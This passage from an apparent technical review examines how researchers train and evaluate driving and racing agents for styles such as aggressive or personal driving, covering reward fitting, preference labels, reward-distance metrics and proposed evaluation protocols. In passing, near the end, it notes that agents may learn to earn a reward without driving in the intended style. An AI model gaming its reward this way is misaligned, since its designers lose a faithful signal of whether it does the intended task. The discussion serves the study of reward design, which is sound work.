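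Liu and colleagues also computed the style values of a human drive, fed them to the model, and found that the new drive's style values followed them closely. The model's own score supplied both sets of values, so this shows that the slider is consistent with the score, but not that a person would agree with either.

The team notes that drivers may see different levels of aggression at the same setting, such as full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction. This is probably because the program compared randomly chosen moments. Under a formula that rewards speed, calm driving on an empty road can score higher than an aggressive turn at 20 km/h, so the style value partly measures the situation. Comparing only actions in similar situations should reduce this effect, much as the Gran Turismo experts compared only races in the same car.

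### Driving from a questionnaire

Two people who both count as moderately aggressive may still drive differently, and a slider with one axis can't capture that difference. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead conditions the driving on a description of the person. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, and each then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator.

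One network turns driver $m$'s questionnaire into a list of numbers $z_p^m$, and another turns a stretch of their driving into a list $z_b^m$. Training brings the two lists together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_p^m, z_b^m)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\text{sim}(z_p^j, z_b^m)/\tau\big)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. In effect, the networks play a matching game. Given a stretch of driving, they have to pick out the questionnaire of the person who was at the wheel.

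The team then took a model that could already drive, gave it the questionnaire numbers as an input, and tuned it with a reward for acting as that driver had acted. To make the model pay attention to the input, they also showed it driver $m$'s situations with the profile of the driver least like $m$. The target action was then $m$'s own action, scaled by the ratio of the two drivers' average actions. If $m$ typically used twice as much throttle as the other driver, the target should presumably be half of $m$'s throttle. (The published formula has the ratio the other way up, which would double it.)

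Wang and colleagues tuned the model on 25 drivers and kept five for testing. They grouped all the drivers into clusters by their recorded driving and checked how often the model's drives fell into the right person's cluster. Ten evaluators also rated how much the model's drives resembled the person's own. The team gives detailed results for four drivers and compares them with an adjustable policy whose speed and comfort weights they set from each driver's measurements:

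| | Driver 1 (seen) | Driver 2 (seen) | Driver 3 (unseen) | Driver 4 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the right cluster, questionnaire | 92% | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| In the right cluster, speed and comfort weights | 42% | 58% | 25% | 33% |
| Similarity out of 10, questionnaire | 8.7 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Similarity out of 10, speed and comfort weights | 5.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Each driver had 12 test routes, so the gap between 92% and 83% is a single route. A questionnaire about someone's background and habits works surprisingly well for a driver whose driving the model never saw. However, the result was fragile, since a cruder way of summarising the questionnaire text lowered the figure for driver 3 from 83% to 25%.

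The cluster test is also easier than recognising an individual driver. Drivers 1 and 4 were fast, averaging 8.5 and 8.8 metres per second in the model's drives, while drivers 2 and 3 averaged 5.6 and 6.4. A model that learned only "fast" and "careful" might therefore do well on the test. The evaluators' ratings would be more informative if some had compared driver 1's own driving with the model's version of driver 4. If those pairs also scored around 8, the model would have captured a type of driver rather than the individual.

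The model learns driving habits from recordings, without preference labels, so it may not suit passengers who want to be driven more calmly than they drive themselves.

Passengers can also adjust the driving with an instruction such as "I'm late for work". Wang and colleagues used a reward with weights for safety, efficiency and comfort. A language model proposed weights and limits for each instruction, and experts reviewed them, so the meaning of "aggressive" came from the language model and the experts. Aggressive instructions raised the driving model's efficiency score by 19% over conservative ones. When the team kept the three weights fixed, the difference was under 3%. All five evaluators rated the driving model above two rivals at matching the instructions, for every style and type of scenario.

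### A tuned copy for each style

Separate models are more practical if they share most of their training. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) first trained a path generator on up to 6 million samples of ordinary driving, with 200 passes through the data. They then tuned it for 10 passes on about 67,000 frames of driving tagged "aggressive". A defensive version could start from the same generator, but the team tested only the aggressive one.

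The generator starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves a path for the next four seconds. For every recorded scene it produces eight paths. Each receives the reward

$$R = -0.5\,D_{\text{avg}} - 0.5\,D_{\text{final}},$$

where $D_{\text{avg}}$ measures how far the path is from the human's aggressive path on average and $D_{\text{final}}$ how far apart they end. The program subtracts the mean reward of the eight paths and divides by their standard deviation. Paths that come out positive become more likely, and the others less likely. A small extra term discourages the generator from forgetting how it drove before.

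The human feedback in the title therefore mostly takes the form of demonstrations with style tags. To find suitable scenes, Li and colleagues examined moments when human drivers took over from the automated system. They sorted these into six categories, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used the categories to write rules for finding similar scenes. Takeovers are a clever source of labels because a driver who overrides a hesitant car expresses a preference without being asked.

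In the evaluation, five professional annotators compared pairs of paths without knowing which model had produced them, and chose the one that better fitted the aggressive style. They judged the tuned model better than or equal to the original 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a model tuned on the same data by ordinary imitation.

Ties count in the tuned model's favour in these figures, so an exact copy of the original would score 100%. The 75% means that annotators preferred the original about a quarter of the time, and either preferred the tuned model or called a tie the rest of the time. The team also chose the 199 test scenes because the original's driving there was far from the target style, which left the most room for improvement.

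On ordinary scenes, tuning by imitation raised the average distance between generated and human paths from 1.04 to 1.23, while the reward-based method lowered it to 0.91. The reward-based method also made the generated paths less varied on aggressive scenes. Users can switch between tuned copies of the model but can't ask for a style in between.

### Dials that a designer defines

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained one policy that takes weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency as inputs. Unlike the questionnaire and the tuned copy, this lets the user turn each weight up or down. A fifth reward, for basic driving, includes penalties for collisions and leaving the road and doesn't depend on the user.

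The policy can learn many styles in one training run because the program stores the five rewards separately. The program picks random weights for the rewards on each drive, and can later reuse the recorded steps with other weights to calculate how much a different user would have valued the driving. A drive that is poor practice for a comfortable style may therefore still help the policy learn a fast one.

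The designers defined aggressiveness as

$$r_{\text{agg}} = 0.1\,|a_{\text{long}}| + 0.1\,|a_{\text{lat}}| + 0.3\,|\text{yaw rate}| - 0.2\,|\Delta a_{\text{long}}|,$$

where $a_{\text{long}}$ and $a_{\text{lat}}$ are acceleration along and across the car's direction, the yaw rate is how fast the car turns, and the last term discourages it from alternating between throttle and brake. Other cars don't appear in the formula. An agent can score well by swerving on an empty road, and one that tailgates at a steady speed on a straight scores nothing.

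The weights had their intended effects over 480 drives. A higher speed weight raised average speed, a higher aggressiveness weight raised acceleration, and a higher comfort weight reduced jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. All three effects were highly significant. But the policy did not yet drive well, completing 57% of its route on average across ten trained agents and seven scenarios. Surmann and colleagues conclude that the agent maintains robust driving performance while adapting to preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the low completion rate.

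Sony's racing agent in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* has a dial that does involve other cars. The policy receives style settings $\theta$ along with its view of the race, and its reward is

$$r(s,a;\theta) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + r_{\text{styles}}(s,a;\theta).$$

For aggressiveness, $\theta$ consists of two distances in metres: a margin along the track, $\xi_{\text{lon}}$, from 0 to 2, and a margin across it, $\xi_{\text{lat}}$, from 0 to 1. The style reward is a penalty summed over nearby opponents:

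$$r_{\text{styles}} = \sum_i \Big[\min(0,\; d_{\text{lon},i} - \xi_{\text{lon}}) + \min(0,\; d_{\text{lat},i} - \xi_{\text{lat}})\Big],$$

where $d_{\text{lon},i}$ and $d_{\text{lat},i}$ are the shortest distances between the two car bodies in each direction. Suppose that the agent is alongside an opponent with 0.4 metres between them. The cars overlap lengthwise, so $d_{\text{lon}} = 0$. With both margins at zero, there is no penalty. With margins of 0.5 and 0.25, the penalty is 0.5 at every step, and with the largest margins it is $2 + 0.6 = 2.6$.

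Taken literally, the formula penalises a pass even if the agent leaves three metres of space, because the cars still overlap lengthwise. The team, however, describes the margins as setting a penalty region around each opponent, which suggests that a wide pass should incur no penalty. Either way, a larger margin increases the penalty for close racing. The rest of the reward, including the collision penalties, is the same as GT Sophy's, so turning up the aggression makes the agent willing to get closer without reducing the penalty for contact.

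The team tested this agent in four-lap races between five identical cars, using 50 models of racing car across the races. Smaller lateral margins helped agents that started at the back to gain more places and win more often. They also helped agents that started in front to stay there by blocking opponents. In both cases, the agents also collided more. With larger margins, they kept their distance and backed away when another car came close.

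These results fit the everyday meaning of aggressive racing better than those of Muslimani and colleagues, whose agents hit more cars than the default agents without gaining more places. The distance margins at least produced a driver that benefits from taking risks. The comparison isn't fair, though, because Muslimani and colleagues' agents started last of 20 and had no one behind them to block.

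Other adjustable penalty weights in Gran Turismo control tyre wear and fuel use. At their highest settings, they delayed the next pit stop by up to 60% and added two to three seconds to each lap. The team also trained with negative weights, which reward what the penalty normally discourages. A negative weight on tyre wear produced drifting.

A shared policy might drive each style worse than a specialist would. Sony's team tested this only in *Horizon Forbidden West*, an action game in which the agent fights machines and the styles are choices of weapon and tactics. For three of the five styles tested, specialists won 3 percentage points more fights than the shared agent and followed the style about equally well. For the other two, specialists won 71% and 65% of fights, while the shared agent won 99% and 96%. One of those two specialists followed its style more closely than the shared agent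 did, which may explain its lower win rate. The shared agent took about three days to train on one high-end graphics processor. Separate runs of the same length for its 18 trained styles would take 54 days.

### Letting judges set the dial

| Approach | Who or what defines the style | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of rewards | The judges | Nothing, until someone trains a policy on each reward |
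| Slider fitted to comparisons | Whoever supplies the comparisons, so far a formula | One number |
| Driver questionnaire | The driver's recorded habits | The profile, and spoken instructions |
| Tuned copy | People who tag the drives | Which copy to use |
| Reward weights | The designer | Four weights |
| Distance margins | The designer | Two distances |

With an adjustable parameter, a designer who finds an opponent too pushy can widen its margin and see the change in the next race. But the designer has to decide in advance whether aggression means closeness or acceleration, and a judge who means something else has no parameter to adjust. With labels, judges can apply their own meaning of aggression, but they have to watch and rank many drives.

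The two can work together. Once a policy with a dial exists, labels only have to find the right setting. Record two drives with lateral margins $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, in the same car and from the same start, and ask the judge which is closer to the level of aggression they want. If their ideal margin is $\xi^*$, a simple model of the answer is

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-k\,[(\xi_2 - \xi^*)^2 - (\xi_1 - \xi^*)^2]\big)},$$

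where $k$ measures how reliable the judge is. Each answer shows on which side of the midpoint the ideal probably lies. Start with margins of 0.25 and 0.75 metres. If the judge picks 0.25, the ideal is probably below 0.5, so the next pair could be 0.125 and 0.375. Five correct answers would narrow a range of one metre to about three centimetres. Judges will make mistakes when the ideal is near the midpoint, so a real session would take longer, but it would need no further training.

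If a policy takes reward weights as an input, the methods for fitting rewards to preference labels work unchanged, and the existing policy can use the fitted weights without retraining. The weights must lie within the range used in the policy's training. One version of Sony's agent accepts overtaking weights from 0 to 2, but the aggressive rewards that Muslimani and colleagues fitted with Soft-TAC had overtaking weights of 2.7 to 2.8. If the two features use the same units, that agent would need training over a wider range before it could use those rewards.

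Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh have already used people's answers in this way for road driving, to adjust a car trained beforehand for many possible preferences. Liu and colleagues fitted their slider itself to comparisons, but a formula rather than people supplied the answers.

Neither Gran Turismo study used labels to set a style control, although Muslimani and colleagues had nearly everything they needed to do so, because their experts ranked races driven by a style-conditioned policy. If they kept the style settings for each race, they could use the same rankings to find which settings the experts saw as most aggressive and most timid, without new labels or training runs.

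## Checking the learned style against the intended one

Whether a team trains one agent per style or one agent with an adjustable style, it has to check that the driving matches what the designers intended. This means checking if the reward ranks the recorded drives as the judge did, if the trained agent drives measurably differently on the track, and if a person who knew nothing about the training would call the driving aggressive or timid. The results can differ. For example, the timid rewards for Gran Turismo contradict most of their labels, yet the agents trained on them drove cautiously.

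### How well the racing rewards match the labels

TAC converts directly into a share of correctly ordered pairs. For the racing rewards that Muslimani and colleagues fitted, the shares are:

| Reward | TAC | Pairs in the judge's order |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, Soft-TAC | 0.97 | 98.5% |
| Fast, cross-entropy | 0.965 | 98% |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 0.77 | 88% |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 0.56 to 0.69 | 78% to 84% |
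| Timid, Soft-TAC | −0.27 to −0.24 | 36% to 38% |
| Timid, cross-entropy | −0.32 to −0.27 | 34% to 36% |

The aggressive Soft-TAC rewards match the experts on about 104 of the 118 pairs, and the cross-entropy ones on 92 to 100.

The fast rewards show that two rewards with nearly the same TAC can produce different driving. The two losses differ by about four pairs out of 1,429, and rounding makes even that difference uncertain, yet the Soft-TAC agents lapped Sarthe seven seconds faster. Muslimani and colleagues attribute the low cross-entropy weight to a few misordered pairs whose large gradients offset those of all the others. Whether the progress weight ended near 0.5 or near 7 therefore depended on a few labels. TAC hardly changes between those values because almost any weight in that range puts the recorded laps in the same order. The default weight of 1.0 is also in that range, so the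 default reward would presumably score about the same.

The timid rewards match little more than a third of the timid labels, fewer than the half that random guessing would match on average. If the timid labels are the aggressive ones reversed, the timid rewards would measure aggression better than timidity, since they would agree with the aggressive labels on nearly two-thirds of the pairs.

Muslimani and colleagues don't explain the negative scores. The lower limit on the weights is probably part of the reason, because it kept the program from penalising passing. The fixed progress term may also have contributed if the team discounted the returns, because metres covered early in a race would then count for more, favouring a driver who overtook many cars at the start. The collision penalty had a slight effect in the opposite direction. Rewards with a penalty of about 0.8 match 40 pairs,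 those with 2.2 to 2.5 match 43, and the one with 4.9 matches 45.

A reward can rank recorded races in the wrong order and still train a cautious driver, because the agent learns from how changes in its own driving affect its reward. Under the timid Soft-TAC reward, passing brings no bonus, and the penalty for a collision is about five times as large as under the default reward. These incentives don't depend on how the recorded races compare in total reward.

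For Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues published the final TAC of all eleven people who tuned the reward by hand. Three people ended below 0.5, and their agents never landed on the pad. The other eight scored between 0.61 and 0.81, with widely varying results. Agents trained on one person's reward, which scored 0.62, always landed on the pad, while those trained on another's, which scored 0.68, never did. In this task, a low TAC was a reliable warning, but a moderately high one was little help in predicting whether agents would land. The timid racing rewards show that a low TAC can also be a false warning.

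### Held-out labels

Agreement with labels is stronger evidence when the program didn't use those labels to choose the weights. Muslimani and colleagues don't describe any held-out labels for the racing rewards. They tracked TAC, accuracy and loss during fitting and kept the best version, so they apparently used the same labels to fit the reward and to evaluate it.

The program learned only one or two weights, so the scores would probably drop slightly on new labels. But even a short formula can fit old results by accident, as the one without lap times did at Monza.

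A team that holds out racing labels should hold out whole groups of races, because some pairs in a ranking follow from others. The 21 groups are too few for one fixed split, because accuracy on a test set of about 40 pairs would have a standard error of at least five percentage points. It would be better to fit the weights to 20 groups, predict the pairs in the remaining group, and repeat this until every group has been left out once. Fitting two weights 21 times takes very little compute, and each of the 118 pairs is predicted by a reward fitted without it.

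Even held-out labels don't cover the new kinds of driving that training produces, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*.

### How many labels, and how long a clip

Muslimani and colleagues also tested how stable TAC is. They created several rewards with random overtaking and collision weights, then scored each one on 30 random samples of 25, 50, 75 and 100 labels from the full 118. The average score stayed about the same at every sample size, and the standard error shrank as the samples grew.

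Random sampling should produce a stable average. But someone who has collected only 25 labels has just one sample, and for a reward that matches 88% of the full set, its score would typically differ from the full-set score by about 0.11. With 100 labels the difference would be about 0.03, partly because the sample contains most of the full set of 118. A stable score also isn't necessarily useful. In the automated reward search, TAC wasn't much help until it had around 100 comparisons.

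In another test, the team kept the labels from whole races but computed TAC on segments of 50 to 1,000 steps. Full recordings ran from 2,040 to 12,407 steps. Segments of 500 steps or more gave scores comparable to those from full recordings, but the scores from shorter segments were less similar.

At ten steps per second, 500 steps last 50 seconds, less than a fifth of a lap at Sarthe. Judging style from clips that short would save experts a lot of time, but this test can't show that they can do it, because they had watched whole races. The discount factor may also explain the result. If the team used the one from racing, which gives almost all the weight to the first 50 seconds, and took the segments from the start of each race, 500 steps would match the full race whatever happened later.

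### Measuring the distance between two rewards

TAC depends on which drives somebody recorded. Other researchers compare reward functions directly, which first requires deciding when two rewards count as the same. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't settle this. Skalse and colleagues note that multiplying a reward by a large constant changes its values greatly but doesn't change how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal but rank all policies in opposite orders.

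The usual way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and score the agent's driving by the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this can make a good reward look bad if training fails, or a bad reward look good if the test never exposes its mistake. Suppose a designer ranks a clean pass above waiting and waiting above a shove, but the learned reward ranks the shove above waiting. On a wide track the agent always finds room for a clean pass, so the mistake shows up only on a narrow track, where the agent shoves instead of waiting.

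Gleave and colleagues' own method, EPIC, treats two rewards as equal if they differ only by a positive multiple and by potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the situation. Over a whole drive, each potential cancels against the next, so shaping can't change which driving is best.

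The Gran Turismo overtaking feature is close to shaping. It rewards changes in the gap to nearby cars, so its potential $\Phi$ is roughly the agent's lead over each opponent, limited to the range from 40 metres behind to 20 metres ahead. It differs from shaping only in omitting the discount factor $\gamma$, which leaves a small reward of $(1-\gamma)\Phi$ at each step, so the agent keeps gaining a little for every opponent behind it. With an overtaking weight of 2.8, being 20 metres ahead of a car instead of 40 metres behind it adds about $60 \times 2.8 \times 0.0104 \approx 1.7$ points per step, as much as 1.7 metres of extra progress.

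To remove shaping, EPIC replaces each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are situations and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential at $s$, it lowers the first term and raises $-R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so the change cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a broad set of transitions, meaning moves from one situation to the next. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

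Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the damage from training on the wrong reward. The loss in return, measured by reward $R_A$, is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward per step, and $K$ grows when the sampled transitions poorly cover what the best policies do. An agent earning that typical reward at every step would have a return of $\lVert R_A\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$. Even with perfect coverage, the bound guarantees a loss smaller than this return only if the distance is below about 0.06.

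Because EPIC pairs situations at random, it asks the reward to score impossible moves, such as a car jumping across the track between two steps. A reward learned from real drives has never seen such moves and can return nonsense for them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with DARD, which uses a model of the environment to draw next situations that could nearly happen. Their results for two learned rewards in their version of Reacher show why this matters:

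| Learned reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | DARD distance | Return of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to preference labels | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

By EPIC distance, the preference-based reward is closer to the true reward, although the agent trained on it did far worse. DARD ranks the rewards correctly, but by a small margin given the gap in returns. The labels in this experiment came from the true reward, so they contained no human disagreement. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD becomes sensitive to noise where all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as with small time steps and a smooth reward. A reward for progress in racing probably has this problem, because a tenth of a second of steering barely changes progress.

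STARC, developed by Skalse and colleagues, also uses the environment's dynamics. It removes shaping and any differences in reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the expected reward unchanged. It then divides each reward function by its size and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, so a large distance also means that a large loss is possible. They show that EPIC provides neither limit under their definition, which covers all pairs of policies instead of only the best ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to data that contain few of the possible transitions.

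All three methods measure the distance between two rewards, so they can show that a learned reward is correct only if the reference reward is. A designer could write a correct reference for lap time, but one who could do so for aggression wouldn't need preference labels. Muslimani and colleagues give this as their reason for using TAC.

When there is no reference, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting rewards with different methods or data, seeing which ones cluster together, and trusting large clusters more. This can fail, as the racing results show. All twelve timid rewards have an overtaking weight of exactly zero, but they share the same lower limit, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Comparing rewards learned from separate experts would be a better check. A large distance between those would indicate that the experts mean different things by "aggressive", or that there were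 too few labels to tell whether they do.

### Behaviour that the experiment didn't select

Measurements of driving are weak confirmation of a style if the team has already used them to build the experiment. The race counts in Gran Turismo had several earlier uses:

| Measure | Part of the style's definition | Behind a learned weight | Used to select policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
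| Trips off the track | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Overtaking attempts | Yes | Yes, as ground gained | Yes |
| Finishing place | No | No | Yes, for aggressive agents |

Selection may explain why the default agents had two different collision counts, and its effect can be large. Suppose the collision counts of the 440 policies saved in one run differ only by chance, with an average of 10 per race and a standard deviation of 3. The highest count will be about 19.

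Comparisons with default agents chosen by the same rules still show that the learned weights changed the driving, but they don't show that "aggressive" describes the change correctly. To check that, the team needs measurements that were not used in the labels, the reward or the selection. It could measure the gap to other cars, the time spent alongside them, and how much later the agent brakes when other cars are nearby than when it is alone. The gap would be especially useful for checking timid driving.

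### A benchmark for personal driving styles

Research on road driving has tried to build a general score for driving style. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, recorded 50 people driving in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove four routes of about a kilometre, two of them eight times each and the other two twice each. The repeats show how much each person's driving varies on the same road.

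The team describes each drive with ten indicators, selected from a longer list because they differed most between drivers after adjusting for the median driver. The printed formula subtracts the median, so the selection depends on the indicators' units, but dividing by the median would fix this. The team rescales the indicators separately for each route so that a fast road doesn't make every driver look aggressive.

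To compare two sets of drives $X$ and $Y$, they use a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A function $k$ gives the similarity of any two drives, up to 1 for identical ones. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(X,X)} + \overline{k(Y,Y)} - 2\,\overline{k(X,Y)}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+\text{MMD}},$$

where each bar means an average over pairs of drives. If the drives in $X$ resemble those in $Y$ as much as they resemble each other, MMD is near zero and the score is near 1. With the type of similarity function the team chose, the score can't fall below about 0.41.

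Drives by the same person scored 0.941 on average, compared with 0.681 for drives by different people. Some of this gap exists because the team chose the indicators that best separated these same drivers. Testing the indicators on 50 new people would show how much of the gap remains.

Dong and colleagues then tuned the last stage of an existing driving model to match a particular driver's indicators. This raised the average score from 0.665 to 0.680, and scores rose for 84% of drivers on one route and 76% on the other. But if these scores are comparable with those for the human drives, the tuned model was still no more similar to its target driver than one human driver is to another.

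The benchmark includes a similar test for aggressive driving, on a different dataset. Tuning on aggressive drives raised the model's similarity to aggressive driving from 0.845 to 0.861 and lowered its similarity to normal driving from 0.944 to 0.931. The model moved in the intended direction but still drove much more like a normal driver than an aggressive one, so reporting only the increase would be misleading.

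In a comparison of training methods, preference learning did reasonably well:

| Method | Style score |
|---|---|
| Inferring a reward from demonstrations | 0.659 |
| Supervising the style indicators directly | 0.669 |
| Preference learning | 0.680 |
| Copying the driver's actions | 0.681 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 0.706 |

However, this isn't a fair test of preference learning. The score increases with similarity on the ten indicators that Dong and colleagues' method trains the model to match. It is also based on how people drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. The published description doesn't give the source of the preference labels or the reason the team's method scores 0.706 here and 0.680 in the main results.

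The team also ran a preference study with 50 people, in which 76% preferred the tuned model to the original on one route and 72% did on the other. If each person answered once per route, those majorities are 38 and 36 people, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Dong and colleagues conclude that their score agrees with how people perceive style.

The study can't support a claim that strong. Its description omits what question people answered, whether they were the drivers whose style the model imitated, and whether they knew which model was which. They may simply have preferred the better driver, because tuning also raised the model's general driving score on the benchmark from 58 to 70. To test whether people recognize their own style, researchers could show them the model tuned to their driving next to one tuned to somebody else's, and ask which drives like them. The evaluators in *Drive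 My Way* at least rated similarity directly.

### A test for an aggressive or timid racer

The Gran Turismo agents could go through a stricter test, most of which needs only recordings and people to watch them:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the rule for choosing policies, such as the last one saved in each run. Write down the main measurements and what would count as success.
2. Ask two new experts to rank fresh groups of races separately, in cars that the original labels didn't cover. Compare the reward's agreement with each expert to their agreement with each other.
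3. Include a control agent trained on the default reward without its collision penalty, to see whether the labels for aggressive driving added anything.
4. Start the agents in the middle of the field as well as at the back, so that they have someone to block. Use opponents other than the built-in drivers, including people.
5. Repeat the comparison at Maggiore with newly trained agents and unchanged reward weights.
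6. Show other judges one race each by an aggressive, a default and a timid agent, in the same car and from the same start, in random order. Ask them to rank the three from most aggressive to most timid, and tell them nothing about the training.

A judge who guesses gets all three in the right order one time in six. With six training runs per style, the team can form six sets of three without using any run twice. A guessing judge would order at least four of the six sets correctly less than 1% of the time. Using each run once is important because even 552 races by a single agent don't show what the same reward would produce in another run. Watching one lap of each race would take a judge about 80 minutes.

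Some comparisons should pair an aggressive agent's race with a default agent's race that had the same number of collisions. If judges can still pick out the aggressive agent, they are responding to something besides the number of collisions. Judges should also say whether the contact looked deliberate or clumsy, since otherwise an agent that just hits more cars could pass the ranking test.

The results would also show what to fix. If the reward's preferences differ from the new experts' much more than the experts' differ from each other's, the reward needs better features or looser limits on its weights. If its preferences match theirs but the blind judges can't tell the agents apart, the agents have probably learned to earn the reward without driving in the intended style. If the judges recognise the style at Sarthe but not at Maggiore, the weights are specific to the track.
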